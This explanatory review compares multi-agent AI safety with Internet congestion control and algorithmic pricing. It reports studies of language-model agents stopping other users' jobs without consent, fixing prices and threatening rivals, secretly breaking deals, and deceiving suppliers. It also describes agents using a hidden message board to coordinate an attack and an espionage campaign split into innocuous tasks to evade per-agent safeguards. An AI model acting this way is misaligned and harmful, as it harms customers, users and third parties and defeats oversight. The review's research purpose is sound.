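Much of the trouble came from agents that never acted. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that acted at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger groups also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Low scores in large groups were also associated with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

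GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't, so a certifier who looked only at the total score would prefer the agents that interfered with other users' jobs. A Claude model judged whether each action had consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

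Both Claude models did better when an extra agent with no jobs of its own directed the others. When its instructions also told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight beat the coordinator. Results were similar in a second environment, where four programmers each wanted a correction merged into shared code before a deadline and there was time to test only some of the corrections. Separate agents achieved about 80 per cent of the best plan's value, and the coordinator achieved just over 90 per cent. The separate agents merged the more important correction first in 19 to 49 per cent of pairs, compared with the half expected from a random order. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities achieved about 97 per cent of the best plan's value, even without a leader.

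In the clinic environment, 17 to 52 agents tried to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, which meant moving routine appointments. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded in 93 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 97 per cent. When the facts arrived over several calls, those rates fell to 57 and 93 per cent. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70 per cent of cases with messages and 81 per cent without them, though they could still read shared patient notes.

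Many of these failures came from poor judgement by individual agents. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day when they should have displaced a routine visit. Giving every agent stricter booking instructions raised their success rate from 71 to 95 per cent. The coordinator's rate was 84 per cent, but it apparently didn't have the same instructions, so the comparison is biased in the group's favour.

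In a final environment, groups of users shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94 per cent of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had processed the request in only 47 to 67 per cent, because agents often ordered before their new messages reached them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73 per cent then succeeded. Without the check, 46 per cent succeeded when rerun, so the check accounts for only part of the recovery.

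The paper reports results only for groups in which every agent ran the same model. These results cannot show whether an Opus 5 agent that never touches its peers' jobs would lose its own jobs to GPT agents, much as Astraea gave up its bandwidth to CUBIC.

### Rivals that can email each other

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, describes a solo test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several different models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Customers there almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

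Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena. The table covers three later rounds.

| Round | Models | Arena games | Price fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 proposed it, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Models made agreements; Opus 5 broke 11, GPT-5.6 Sol 2 and Kimi K3 1 |
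| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

In these experiments the agents put their threats in writing, whereas economists have to infer from a Q-learner's prices whether it punishes undercutting. In tests from May, Opus 4.8 accepted a rival's proposal, raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent, and warned a seller that had gone below the agreed prices that a price war would ruin that seller first. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds to collude. When Opus 4.8 declined, Andon Labs found that its reason seemed to be avoiding a penalty in the simulation.

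A model's statements about price fixing are a poor guide to its behaviour. In one game described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as market stabilisation. In other business simulations from the same report, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, which explains some of the difference but, according to Andon Labs, not all of it. Despite proposing cartels, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both rivals.

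The July agreements were fragile. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which all three models bought drinks at 1.50 dollars a bottle and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below 2.15. When the others agreed, it charged 2.14. If all three charged 2.15, each would earn 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per bottle sold in the market. A seller that charged 2.14 and attracted nearly all the customers would earn close to 64 cents per bottle sold in the market.

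According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 broke far more agreements than the other two agents. TechFeed reports that it once dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. These breaches were dishonest towards the other sellers, but they probably saved the customers money. A certifier that checked only whether an agent keeps its promises would have preferred a cartel whose members kept their agreements.

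An agent that refuses to collude can still be dishonest. None of the three models in the September round colluded, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

The finding of no collusion rests on four games. A group that colluded in half its games would show no collusion in four games one time in sixteen. The finding also depends on which models took part. In the June games, Opus 4.8 never started a cartel but joined when Fable 5 invited it, so in a market without Fable 5 it might have appeared not to collude. The September games do not show how Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol would respond to an invitation to join a cartel.

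A model's refusal to agree on prices does not always carry over to its next version. GPT-5.5 never accepted a price agreement in five games, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the next OpenAI model in the Arena, proposed one.

Solo results predict Arena results only roughly. For the September models, Andon Labs published average balances from six solo runs and four Arena games, which is enough to calculate harm the way Ware and colleagues do for network flows.

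| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 0.12 |

The best solo model also won the Arena, but Grok 4.7's 1,300-dollar lead over Opus 5.5 disappeared. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly gives 11,182 dollars as Opus 5's average balance in the July competition, when that figure is the model's solo balance on Andon Labs' leaderboard.

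Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the shared-budget experiments, where their behavior seems to have been the reverse of their behavior in the Arena. Opus 5 never cancelled a peer's job in the shared-budget runs but broke the most agreements in the Arena. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that often cancelled peers' jobs, but it broke only two agreements. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Opus 5 worked with copies of itself in one experiment and with different models in the other. The tasks also differed, since a vending operator is instructed to make as much money as possible, while an agent in the shared-budget runs looks after one user's jobs. Separating the two explanations would require running the same task with copies and with different models, which neither research group did.

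### Agents on one team

Anthropic researchers have studied groups in which all agents work towards one goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and organisations made of the same model 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

In a simulated consultancy, agents with different jobs emailed one another as they worked on ten tasks. The tasks were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, such as a bank that increased its loan profits through discriminatory lending. A language model graded each proposal for business value and ethics, using criteria adapted from the published document that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

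A software team did the other two tasks, and the researchers scored each one by running the finished program. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics scores were the share of false articles and the share of missed sepsis cases.

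With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than a single agent on business and worse on ethics in all three kinds of task. The table shows the difference in ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests than the organisations did, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, more than three quarters of the gap in ethics scores for Opus 4.1 remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also found the organisations' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 against 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

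Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and suggest two explanations. The first is that dividing the work narrows what each agent considers. An agent that was asked for financial projections produced them without considering whom the plan would hurt, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Single agents building the news program usually added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but organisations almost never did.

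The second explanation is that agents that noticed a problem failed to stop the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then left the senders out of later emails. In one software run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan that promoted as much misinformation as possible. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

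These explanations come from reading transcripts. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost closed in two of the three rows. In news recommendation the gap stayed the same, although single agents and organisations both scored 0.21 higher than with Opus 4.1. An Opus 4.5 organisation therefore still did better on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

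Shen and colleagues deliberately exclude agents that compete for resources, so their result provides little evidence about whether two rival companies' agents would share a link or a market well. It shows that a team can lose a good property even when one developer chose every member and no member had a reason to defect.

The connection between agents can have a similar effect. Agents normally exchange text, but a newer method saves time and tokens by passing one model's internal representations directly to another through a small trained component called a link. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained such links only on harmless tasks and left the language models unchanged. They then scored each system's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100.

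| Arrangement of agents | Exchanging text | Using trained links |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Three in sequence | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 |

In the two-agent system, the probability that the receiving model began its answer with a refusal fell from 0.84 to 0.29. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with "Sorry", the compliance score dropped from 31.1 to 1.6, so the model could still refuse once it had started to. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded the links for completing tasks but not for preserving refusals. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models have. Even so, the experiment shows that any certificate based on text has a gap, because the link gives the model a kind of input that its safety tests never included.

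### The claim that safety does not compose

Several authors conclude from results like these that a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a version of this claim. The proof describes each agent by a set of capabilities, with rules by which some capabilities together produce others. The *closure* of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the rules can eventually produce from it. An agent is safe if its closure contains nothing from a list *F* of forbidden capabilities.

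The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule:

$$\{u_1, u_2\} \rightarrow f, \qquad F = \{f\}$$

One agent has $u_1$ and the other has $u_2$. The rule needs both, so each agent is safe on its own, but together they satisfy the rule and reach *f*. For example, suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files but cannot contact anyone outside, and the other can send outside email but cannot read the files. If the first passes text to the second, the pair can leak the files.

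Testing agents in pairs can fail for the same reason. If a rule needs three ingredients and three agents hold one each, every pair is safe but all three together are not. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools. About 43 per cent contained a step that needed more than one earlier result at once, so such rules are common in practice, but the figure does not show how often they lead to something forbidden.

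A designer can repair the failure by picking one safe set *S* and giving every agent capabilities only from *S*. All the agents together then have only capabilities from *S*, and another theorem in Spera's paper shows that every subset of a safe set is safe, so the group is safe whatever its size. Spera's conclusion that better design of the components cannot repair the failure is therefore too strong. In the example, the repair means that no agent gets outside email. This makes the system less useful, and it works only if every agent obeys the limit, just as equal sharing on a network link required all senders to follow the same contract.

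The model also leaves out most of what went wrong on links and in markets. Its capabilities are fixed, so no agent adapts to another. Its agents have no goals, so it treats an agent that would refuse to pass on the confidential text the same as one that would pass it on. It shows that a bad outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and Spera lists a version with probabilities as an open problem. A sender that starves its neighbours needs no capability from anyone else, and each seller in a cartel could always have posted the high price by itself. Such agents already have these options, and meeting each other changes which ones they use.

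*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), makes the broader claim that the structure of a group, rather than the alignment or size of its models, determines its safety. In their experiment, four copies of one model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate and decided on artificial credit applications. The agents either spoke in turn, in each of the 24 possible orders, or voted separately before a judge decided.

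With a small model of 3 billion parameters, the approval rate ranged from 67 to more than 95 per cent depending on the order in which the agents spoke. Rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first. Testing only one agent, or only one speaking order, would not have shown this effect.

The larger model was less sensitive to order, although Bajaj and colleagues write that the effect grows with scale. The paper reports two different spreads for each model size, about 28 or 59 percentage points for small models and 14 or more than 21 for large ones, but the larger model's spread is smaller on either reading. Model size also affected voting. When the agents voted, the small model approved 98 per cent of all applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. A model with 70 billion parameters approved 75 per cent of the applicants with low scores and 90 per cent of those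 with high ones.

They also found that large models speaking in turn agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time, which they take as a sign that each model copied the one before. Agreement alone does not prove copying, because instances of the same model might agree often even if they could not see each other's answers.

This evidence suggests that training individual models is still worthwhile. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly removed the organisations' ethics gap in two kinds of task, without changing how the agents worked together. Better instructions to each agent fixed most of the clinic's failures. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 refused to fix prices even when one rival proposed it and another accepted.

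Such a refusal is a guarantee about the model's own conduct, like a sender's backoff, and a model could in principle keep to it regardless of its rivals. In a market where customers choose the cheapest seller, a single seller that refuses and keeps its price low can undermine a cartel among the others. But refusing to make an agreement does not by itself lower prices. The Claude and Gemini sellers in Lee's markets could not message each other, and their prices still settled well above the competitive level.

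## What deployed algorithms have done on the Internet and in markets

The language-model agents in these experiments interacted only with peers that researchers had picked, whereas deployed algorithms must share a link or market with whatever is already there. BBR has one of the longest records of such deployment among recent algorithms. People wrote its rules, so its history shows how a new peer can affect existing traffic but provides no evidence about learning.

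### BBR's first ten years

Google tested BBR beside older algorithms around the time of its release in 2016. In one test that Google reported to the IETF, a BBR flow took 40 per cent of a link and left 60 per cent to a single CUBIC flow. That result was correct, but it held for only one competitor. *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, by Philip, Seshan and colleagues, reports that when researchers repeated the test with 16 CUBIC flows, BBR still took 40 per cent. Each CUBIC flow got less than 4 per cent, whereas an equal split among the 17 flows would have given each 5.9 per cent.

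Large companies had adopted BBR before this problem became widely known in 2019. By then, 22 per cent of the 20,000 most popular websites used BBR, and it carried an estimated 40 per cent or more of Internet traffic (Huston, 2024, *Bytes from IETF 120*). *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (Mishra, Sun and colleagues, 2019) predicted that some variant of BBR would replace CUBIC as the dominant algorithm, but by 2024 BBR's share of the most popular sites had shrunk.

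Google responded to the criticism with version 2, which reacts to packet loss, and in 2023 with version 3. Announcing version 3 in *Linux TCP BBRv3 open source release and IETF 117 talk video*, Cardwell (2023) warned that "many conclusions about BBRv2 will no longer apply". Huston shows version 2 sharing a link with CUBIC about equally. He also reports a later laboratory test of version 3 at 100 megabits per second with a delay of 10 milliseconds. One version 3 flow put as much pressure on the link as 16 CUBIC flows, about the same as version 1 did. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024), in *BBRv3 in the public Internet*, found an even larger imbalance on a link that marks packets to warn of congestion before it has to drop them. There, one version 3 flow took about 99 per cent of the capacity from five CUBIC flows. These results don't contradict the large improvements that Ware and colleagues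 measured on some slower links, but they show that a newer version does not guarantee fairer sharing. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) repeated the experiments behind two influential models of BBR and found that version 3 clearly departed from their predictions.

All three versions are now in use. Google (2024) reported using version 3 for all public TCP traffic from google.com and YouTube, while still comparing it with version 1 for some users of QUIC, a newer transport protocol. Ahsan (2025), in *BBR v3 latest status*, noted that the main Linux kernel did not include version 3 and that Windows 11 had version 2. sysdesign-wiki's *BBRv3* quotes a May 2026 post in which Cloudflare, a large content network, said it was gradually expanding its use of version 3.

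According to Cardwell and colleagues, the IETF's congestion control working group adopted the BBR specification in October 2024, eight years after BBR's release. A further draft appears on the IETF mailing list, dated 6 July 2026.

Most of this is field evidence about who runs BBR. The figures for how much bandwidth it takes from other connections come from laboratories. Philip, Seshan and colleagues point out that nobody has published measurements of how fairly connections share the congested links in the core of the Internet, because outside researchers have no access to those links. On home links in rich countries, there may be little competition for bandwidth. A household with 300 megabits per second can run several high-definition streams at 50 megabits per second each without filling the link.

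Google's own trials cannot settle the question either. A trial on a small percentage of users can show whether their connections got faster, but not whether the gain came at the expense of other companies' customers or what would happen if everyone switched.

### Thousands of flows on a testbed

A testbed can show what happens as more senders switch to BBR. In *Revisiting TCP Congestion Control Throughput Models & Fairness Properties At Scale*, Philip, Ware and colleagues (2021) used ten pairs of computers to send up to 5,000 flows through one link of 10 gigabits per second, a scale chosen to resemble a link between Internet providers. All the flows had the same round-trip time and ran for up to three hours. The BBR flows used version 1.

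| Flows on the link | Result |
|---|---|
| One BBR flow and thousands of CUBIC or NewReno flows | BBR takes 40% of the link |
| Equal numbers of BBR and CUBIC (or NewReno) flows | BBR takes up to 99.9% |
| Only BBR flows | Jain's index as low as 0.4 |
| Only CUBIC or only NewReno flows | Jain's index above 0.99 |
| Equal numbers of CUBIC and NewReno flows | CUBIC takes 70–80% |

With 5,000 competitors, the single BBR flow got 4 gigabits per second and each of the others got 1.2 megabits per second. An equal split would have given every flow about 2 megabits per second. The BBR flow therefore got about 2,000 times its equal share, but each competitor lost only 40 per cent of its own because the loss was spread across all 5,000. An engineer who looked only at a typical competitor might have called this tolerable. Once half the flows ran BBR, the flows still using older algorithms had a total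 of about 10 megabits per second left.

Some engineers had expected the problem to disappear if everyone adopted BBR, since a few BBR flows share a link well. The results for BBR alone contradict that. A fairness index of 0.4 is equivalent to 40 per cent of the flows sharing the link equally while the rest get nothing. Even on a link of 100 megabits per second, BBR flows became less fair to one another once there were more than ten of them. The researchers suspect that large numbers of flows no longer probe the link at the same time, but they did not check this. A certificate for BBR sharing a link with copies of itself would therefore need to state the number of copies.

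### Real services on a controlled link

*Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to field conditions by testing deployed algorithms, though under laboratory conditions. The system, also called Prudentia, downloads from two live services at once, such as YouTube and Dropbox, through a single link. The companies' own servers send the traffic with whatever software they are running at the time. The researchers choose which services share the link and set its speed (8 or 50 megabits per second), round-trip time and buffer.

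When two services shared a link, the one that did worse got 72 per cent of its fair share on average. A fair share is half the link, unless one service needs less than half, in which case the other's fair share is the rest.

The file-sharing service Mega was the most aggressive service and YouTube was one of the least aggressive, though both used the congestion-control algorithm BBR. A Mega download left a competing OneDrive download with 16 per cent of its fair share on the faster link. YouTube usually left its competitors more than their fair share on the slower link, probably because its player chooses among a few video qualities and prioritizes steady quality over the highest quality.

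Mega opens five BBR flows at once, but that does not fully explain its behaviour. The researchers compared it with five plain BBR flows on the faster link:

| Competitor | Fair share obtained beside five BBR flows | Fair share obtained beside Mega |
|---|---|---|
| Dropbox, which uses BBR | 33% | Almost 90% |
| NewReno and CUBIC flows | 80–90% | 22–27% |

Mega fetches files in batches of five pieces and waits for all five to arrive before requesting more, so its traffic comes in bursts. Dropbox speeds up quickly enough to use the gaps between bursts. NewReno and CUBIC lose packets during each burst and are still recovering when the next one arrives, which leaves part of the link idle. Doubling the buffer largely fixed this and raised their shares above 90 per cent. But on the slower link, the larger buffer cut NewReno's share beside CUBIC from 60 to 28 per cent. An engineer who had certified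 only the congestion control algorithm would have missed the effect of Mega's batches, because the application creates them.

Results for two pairs of services also do not predict the result for a third pair. NewReno got 22 per cent of its fair share when competing with Mega, and the video service Vimeo got 58 per cent when competing with NewReno, yet Vimeo got 104 per cent when competing with Mega. Philip and colleagues looked for a service that could stand in for the others in tests and found none. Testing every pair of the 12 services in both network settings takes them two weeks.

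Those results also go out of date. Between 2022 and 2023, YouTube's performance against the same BBR competitor improved by 172 per cent and Google Drive's by 46 per cent. Google's engineers confirmed that they had retuned YouTube's software and moved Drive to BBR version 3 in that period. A Linux kernel update also made BBR version 1 less harmful to Dropbox and Google Drive but more harmful to YouTube. Most operators the researchers contacted were surprised by how their services affected others.

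### Petrol stations in Germany

In markets, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) comes close to observing what happens when competitors adopt pricing algorithms one after another. It studies the spread of pricing software that became widely available in 2017, using records from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the competition authority almost immediately.

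Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted suddenly at about the same time.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that do not. For example, an owner might buy it because they already expect higher margins. The researchers therefore predicted adoption at each station from adoption at the brand's other stations, which reflects decisions at brand headquarters. This removes the effect of purely local reasons for adopting, but not the effect of any other change that a brand made at all its stations at the same time.

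Where a station had no local competitor, adopting a pricing algorithm did not change its margin. Bichler and colleagues report that where two stations competed and both adopted one, margins rose by 28 per cent. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be a little over 2 cents. Frick notes that when only one of the two adopted, margins did not change significantly.

The software probably raised margins by weakening competition, since margins rose only where two adopters faced each other. If it had raised them only by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors.

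Suppose an inspector had examined the first station to adopt in one of these two-station areas. The inspector could have used real customers, a real competitor and months of data, and would probably have found normal margins. The certificate would have become misleading when the station across the road installed similar software, although nothing had changed at the certified station. A second inspection soon afterwards might have missed the problem as well, because margins rose gradually over about two years. (The lack of a significant effect for single adopters does not prove that there was none, but any effect was too small or too variable for the study to detect.)

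The researchers could not see the programs, and the data do not show how they kept margins high. The programs may have learned to avoid price wars, as some simulated sellers do. But stations change prices about once an hour, so two years allow only some 17,500 rounds, about a third of what even Frick's fast-learning sellers needed. The deployed programs may have learned more efficiently or started with rules that already discouraged undercutting. Two stations may also have bought their programs from the same vendor. These explanations would require different remedies.

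### Fast and slow sellers online

Pricing software can also raise prices without learning. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers could change prices within hours, while others did so daily or weekly. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones' price changes and usually charged less.

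The two-seller market described earlier shows why this can keep both prices up. Suppose the slow seller posts a price for the week, and the fast seller's program always responds with its own most profitable price. The slow seller knows that cutting its price will not win many customers for long, because the fast seller will cut too. Its best choice is 1.64, and the program responds with 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns 0.237 per round and the fast one 0.295, compared with 0.223 each when they set prices simultaneously.

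Neither seller punishes the other or gives up profit to keep prices high. The fast seller has no regret, because its price is always the best reply to its rival's. The slow seller seems to have some, because with the fast seller's price held at 1.55, it could have charged 1.50 and earned 0.254, or 0.017 more. A regret audit with a strict limit would therefore fail the slow seller, which only sets a weekly price, and pass the fast seller, whose program makes undercutting unprofitable. If the slow seller did charge 1.50, the fast seller would cut its price to 1.48, and the slow seller's profit would fall to 0.227.

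High prices came about differently in Germany, where a single adopter had no significant effect. One difference is that German stations already changed their prices several times a day, so a station without the software was not committed to one price for a week.

Bichler and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2015, algorithms helped set prices for about a third of 1,600 top products on Amazon. Musolff (2022), in *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion*, studied sellers on Amazon's marketplace that used such algorithms. The simplest rule is to charge slightly less than the cheapest rival, but two sellers that both follow it soon drive each other down to their minimum prices.

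Some sellers therefore added a "reset". When prices have fallen far enough, or at a fixed time such as during the night, the program jumps back to a high price. A rival program that undercuts by a few cents then raises its own price to just below the new one, and the decline starts again from the higher level. A rule that always undercuts therefore helps to bring high prices back when another seller resets, even though it looks like fierce competition when a certifier tests it against a fixed price. Musolff could observe this because people had written rules simple enough to recognise in the data. It may not be possible to recognise a neural network's rule in the same way.

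### Responsibility when no single algorithm is at fault

Under competition law, liability for collusion depends mostly on whether the sellers agreed. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "contract, combination, or conspiracy", and European Union law requires an agreement or a concerted practice. Sellers are allowed to watch each other's prices and respond independently. Bichler and colleagues note that most jurisdictions allow the kind of tacit collusion that algorithms might learn without communicating.

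Price-fixing is easier to prove when people agree first and then use software to carry out the agreement. In one British case, two online sellers of posters agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and set their repricing programs accordingly. Authorities could prove the agreement without deciding whether the programs had any intent or what they had learned.

Pricing software that competitors share is harder to judge. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on their leases and that the program used these data to recommend rents to all of them. If so, the landlords' contracts with RealPage could count as the agreement needed to prove collusion, even if the landlords never spoke to each other.

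RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars the program from using competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent, and requires any such data used to train it to be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also change features that made landlords less likely to lower rents. These terms limit what information passes between competitors but do not cap the resulting rents.

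Using the same pricing software as a competitor is not in itself illegal under federal law. In August 2025, a federal appeals court in *Gibson v. Cendyn* rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels could reject the software's recommendations, and the claim on appeal did not rest on pooled confidential data.

California and New York have gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, even if that data is public. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and bans pressuring others to adopt the method's recommendations. It also makes such cases easier to bring. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes. It bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents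 with software that collects and analyses several landlords' data to recommend prices.

Both laws target a common program or vendor. They would not cover two petrol stations whose separate programs, without any agreement, each learned that undercutting is unprofitable. Each owner could truthfully say that the program responds only to public prices and that margins did not change when it was installed. To stop the higher prices, a regulator would need a rule about results or about each seller's behaviour, such as the limit on calibrated regret.

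The Internet has even fewer rules of this kind, because nobody licenses congestion control algorithms. Philip, Seshan and colleagues propose that companies carry out "congestion safety audits". A company would publish a goal for how its traffic should share links and an outcome it considers unacceptable, such as leaving competing flows that use any of the five most common algorithms with less than a quarter of their fair share. It would also document regular tests and promise to fix any reproducible violation within a set time, such as 180 days.

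Such an audit certifies a company's conduct but does not guarantee how its algorithm will behave alongside every other algorithm. The paper compares it with security audits, which do not promise that a break-in will never happen. The idea fits the history of BBR, because Google could not have tested every mixture of algorithms in advance but did respond when others found the problem. It would be less useful against Mega, whose behaviour remained unpatched after the Prudentia results appeared. The proposal includes no penalty for a company that ignores it, and the paper leaves open whether regulators should create one.

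### Incidents among deployed AI agents

Language-model agents have a much shorter record. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reviews three cases. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on another company. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, instances of an Anthropic model coordinated through public websites, and the model pressured an outside programmer to accept harmful code. A hacking group divided an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents.

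The espionage case is the clearest failure of a guarantee about single agents. The safeguards judged requests one at a time, and few gave grounds for refusal on their own, although together the tasks made up an attack. Because people planned that combination, the case is evidence that an attacker can get around per-agent checks, but it does not show what independent agents do when they meet by chance.

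In the OpenAI case, agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part, so the group may have made well-behaved agents worse. However, Anderson notes that an agent would probably have found the message board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may instead have brought together agents that would have misbehaved anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same task without the board. The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse such work.

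Two of the three cases began in tests but affected outsiders. In all three, the coordinating agents came from a single developer, so the cases are more like BBR sharing a link with BBR than BBR sharing one with CUBIC. They show that copies of a model can fail together, which matters if one company's agents handle many customers' work. They provide almost no evidence about agents from competing companies that share a budget, a network or a market.

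These three cases are also a selective sample, since they became public only because the developers or a government institute noticed them and chose to disclose them. Gradual failures, such as agents that slowly stop undercutting each other, would be harder to notice. Nobody publishes how often agents from different companies meet without incident, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases.

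## Experiments that change the shared resource or its rules

Google fixed some of BBR's effects on other traffic only after the algorithm had spread across the Internet. Another approach is to change the resource instead of the agents, so that no agent can take much from the others however it behaves. Engineers have known how to do this on a single network link since the 1980s, and economists have begun to test similar rules in simulated markets.

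### Fair queuing

An ordinary router puts packets from all flows into one queue and sends them in the order they arrive, so a flow that sends more packets gets more of the link. With *fair queuing*, the router keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn, skipping any that are empty.

Suppose three flows send at 20, 50 and 90 megabits per second into a link of 100:

1. The router offers each flow a third of the link, or 33.3.
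2. The first flow uses only 20, so the router often finds its queue empty and moves on. That leaves 80 for the other two, or 40 each.
3. Both of them send faster than 40, so their queues fill up, and the router drops 10 from the second flow and 50 from the third.

Under fair queuing, the flows receive 20, 40 and 40. In a single queue that dropped the same fraction of each flow's packets, they would receive 12.5, 31 and 56. If the third flow raised its sending rate to 900, it would still receive 40 under fair queuing, but in the single queue it would receive 93 and leave the other two with a total of about 7.

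On a link with fair queuing, every flow gets either its full demand or at least an equal share of the bandwidth, whatever algorithms the other flows run and however they adapt. The router can guarantee this because it handles all the packets, whereas a sender cannot determine from its own measurements how many flows it is competing with. Fair queuing also limits delay, because a download that overfills its own queue holds up only its own packets and not those of a video call on the same link.

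Under fair queuing, the sender still has to use its share of the link. Astraea left much of a changing link unused even without a competitor, so fair queuing would not have helped it.

Early designs demanded a lot of the router, which needed a queue and a record for every flow. *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet* (Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020) reports that later designs avoid this, and that some need only a single queue with selective dropping. Partial deployment is a bigger limitation. A router protects flows only on its own link, so if the bottleneck is an ordinary queue elsewhere on the path, the aggressive sender still takes more bandwidth than the others.

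Fair queuing also divides a link equally among flows rather than people, so if one household opens nine flows and its neighbour opens one, they get 90 and 10 per cent of the link. The file-sharing service Mega, which opens five flows, could get five sixths of a link it shares with a service that opens one flow. Routers can group packets by source or destination instead, but engineers have never agreed on which grouping is right.

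### A property of the link credited to the sender

Fair queuing can also mislead anyone testing a sender. The configuration files that Astraea's designers published with their code switch on fair queuing in the emulated links. Mazilu and colleagues cannot be certain that the published convergence tests used this setting, but they believe it explains the almost perfect sharing reported for those tests.

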